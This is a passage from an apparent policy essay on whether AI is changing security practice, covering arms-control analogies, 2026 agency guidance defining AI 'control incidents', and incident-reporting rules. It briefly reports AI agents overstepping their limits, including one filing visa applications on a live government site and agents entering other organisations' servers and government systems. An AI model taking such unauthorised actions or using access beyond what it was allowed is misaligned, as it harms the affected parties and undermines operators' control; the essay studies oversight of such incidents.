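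Misuse divides in the same way, depending on who is doing it. Neither Washington nor Beijing would gain if terrorists used AI to make a new disease, so both should count absolute gains. State espionage is close to the opposite, since each government wants to spy and to stop the other from spying. Governments can still agree to limit some of it. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for their own companies. Security firms reported fewer such thefts for a time, but by 2018 the American government had accused China of breaking the promise.

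Chip controls are designed to produce relative gains, as Sullivan's remark shows. Zwetsloot and Dafoe are more hopeful about rivalry in general. They cite the Montreal Protocol and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. They argue that such agreements become possible when leaders see that a danger is collective and that even competitors can gain by reducing it. The missile treaty is the better precedent for AI because it restrained something each side valued. It lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew after the collapse of the Soviet Union, the rival that had made it necessary.

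### Is security practice changing?

Maria Julia Trombetta replied to Deudney that unfamiliar dangers can change how security institutions work. The best evidence for her view in the case of AI is a document of 16 October 2026 that sets out ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, published it with two civilian bodies, the standards institute NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA.

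National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, from a "control incident", in which the AI system is the source. In a control incident, the AI has taken significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. The agencies do not count an outsider tricking the agent into misbehaving as the primary cause of a control incident. An intelligence agency has thus endorsed a category of danger defined by the absence of an enemy.

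The methods also come from accident prevention more than from war. Companies should keep records that agents cannot alter, look for root causes and strengthen their controls before they restart. The document covers near misses, events that could foreseeably have become incidents but didn't. This is close to what Olaf Corry called riskification, which relies on precautions instead of emergency powers.

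It is less clear whether this changes security practice. The guidance is voluntary and builds on NIST's existing cybersecurity advice, so NIST might have published something similar without the National Security Agency. In October, after Anthropic revealed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website while practising on a copy of the form, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents at once. But at the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) observed in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide what to report, when and how. A demand like this has little effect until somebody defines what counts as an incident and checks that developers comply.

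The force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, to design a reporting process. This could be a fair test of Trombetta's argument. If the process passes lessons quickly to other laboratories and to foreign governments, it would show that a defence ministry can learn to treat an accident as an accident. Deudney's view of how such institutions handle shared problems would be supported if the reports are instead classified and never shared. The Pentagon also buys AI from some of the companies that would be reporting their accidents to it, a conflict of interest that NASA does not have when it collects reports from airline pilots.

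The evidence from shared testing is also mixed. The British and American institutes began testing leading models together in 2024, and in 2025 they found weaknesses in an OpenAI agent that the company then fixed. They also belong to a network of ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union, that has run joint tests of agents. This cooperation does not require an enemy. But China does not belong to the network, and in September 2025 the American institute published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The commerce secretary used the comparison to argue against relying on foreign AI. Similar testing methods have therefore served both cooperation on safety and rivalry between countries.

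Most of this testing looks like safety work under another name. The British institute is part of the technology ministry, not the defence ministry, and continued much the same research after changing its name. Its American counterpart, now on its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is still part of NIST. A change in security practice would have to appear in the agencies that already did security work before AI. The October guidance is a small sign of such a change, because the National Security Agency now has its own Super Intelligence Security Center, though an agency can also create a new office to justify more funding.

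Reporting rules outside the security field are more developed, though not much more effective. The Hugging Face incident fell under the European Union's AI Act, but Herbosch (2026) warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that future incidents may not. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but GovAI points out that the rules require neither an independent investigation nor regular sharing of lessons with other developers. California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting under the state's AI safety law. Legislators have set that threshold too high if AI agents can break into another company's servers without triggering a duty to report.

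Australia had the best excuse to treat an AI accident as an attack, since a foreign company's agent had entered its government's systems and the government did not hear of it for about three months. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called the consequences for privacy minor and ordered an urgent review. He then accepted all 18 of its recommendations, which include considering a deadline for reporting incidents and a new offence of failing to prevent harm. He also promised a regulator for AI safety. The government thus treated the company as it would a careless factory owner rather than an attacker. But the company was American and Australia is an ally of the United States, so an agent from a Chinese laboratory would have been a harder test.
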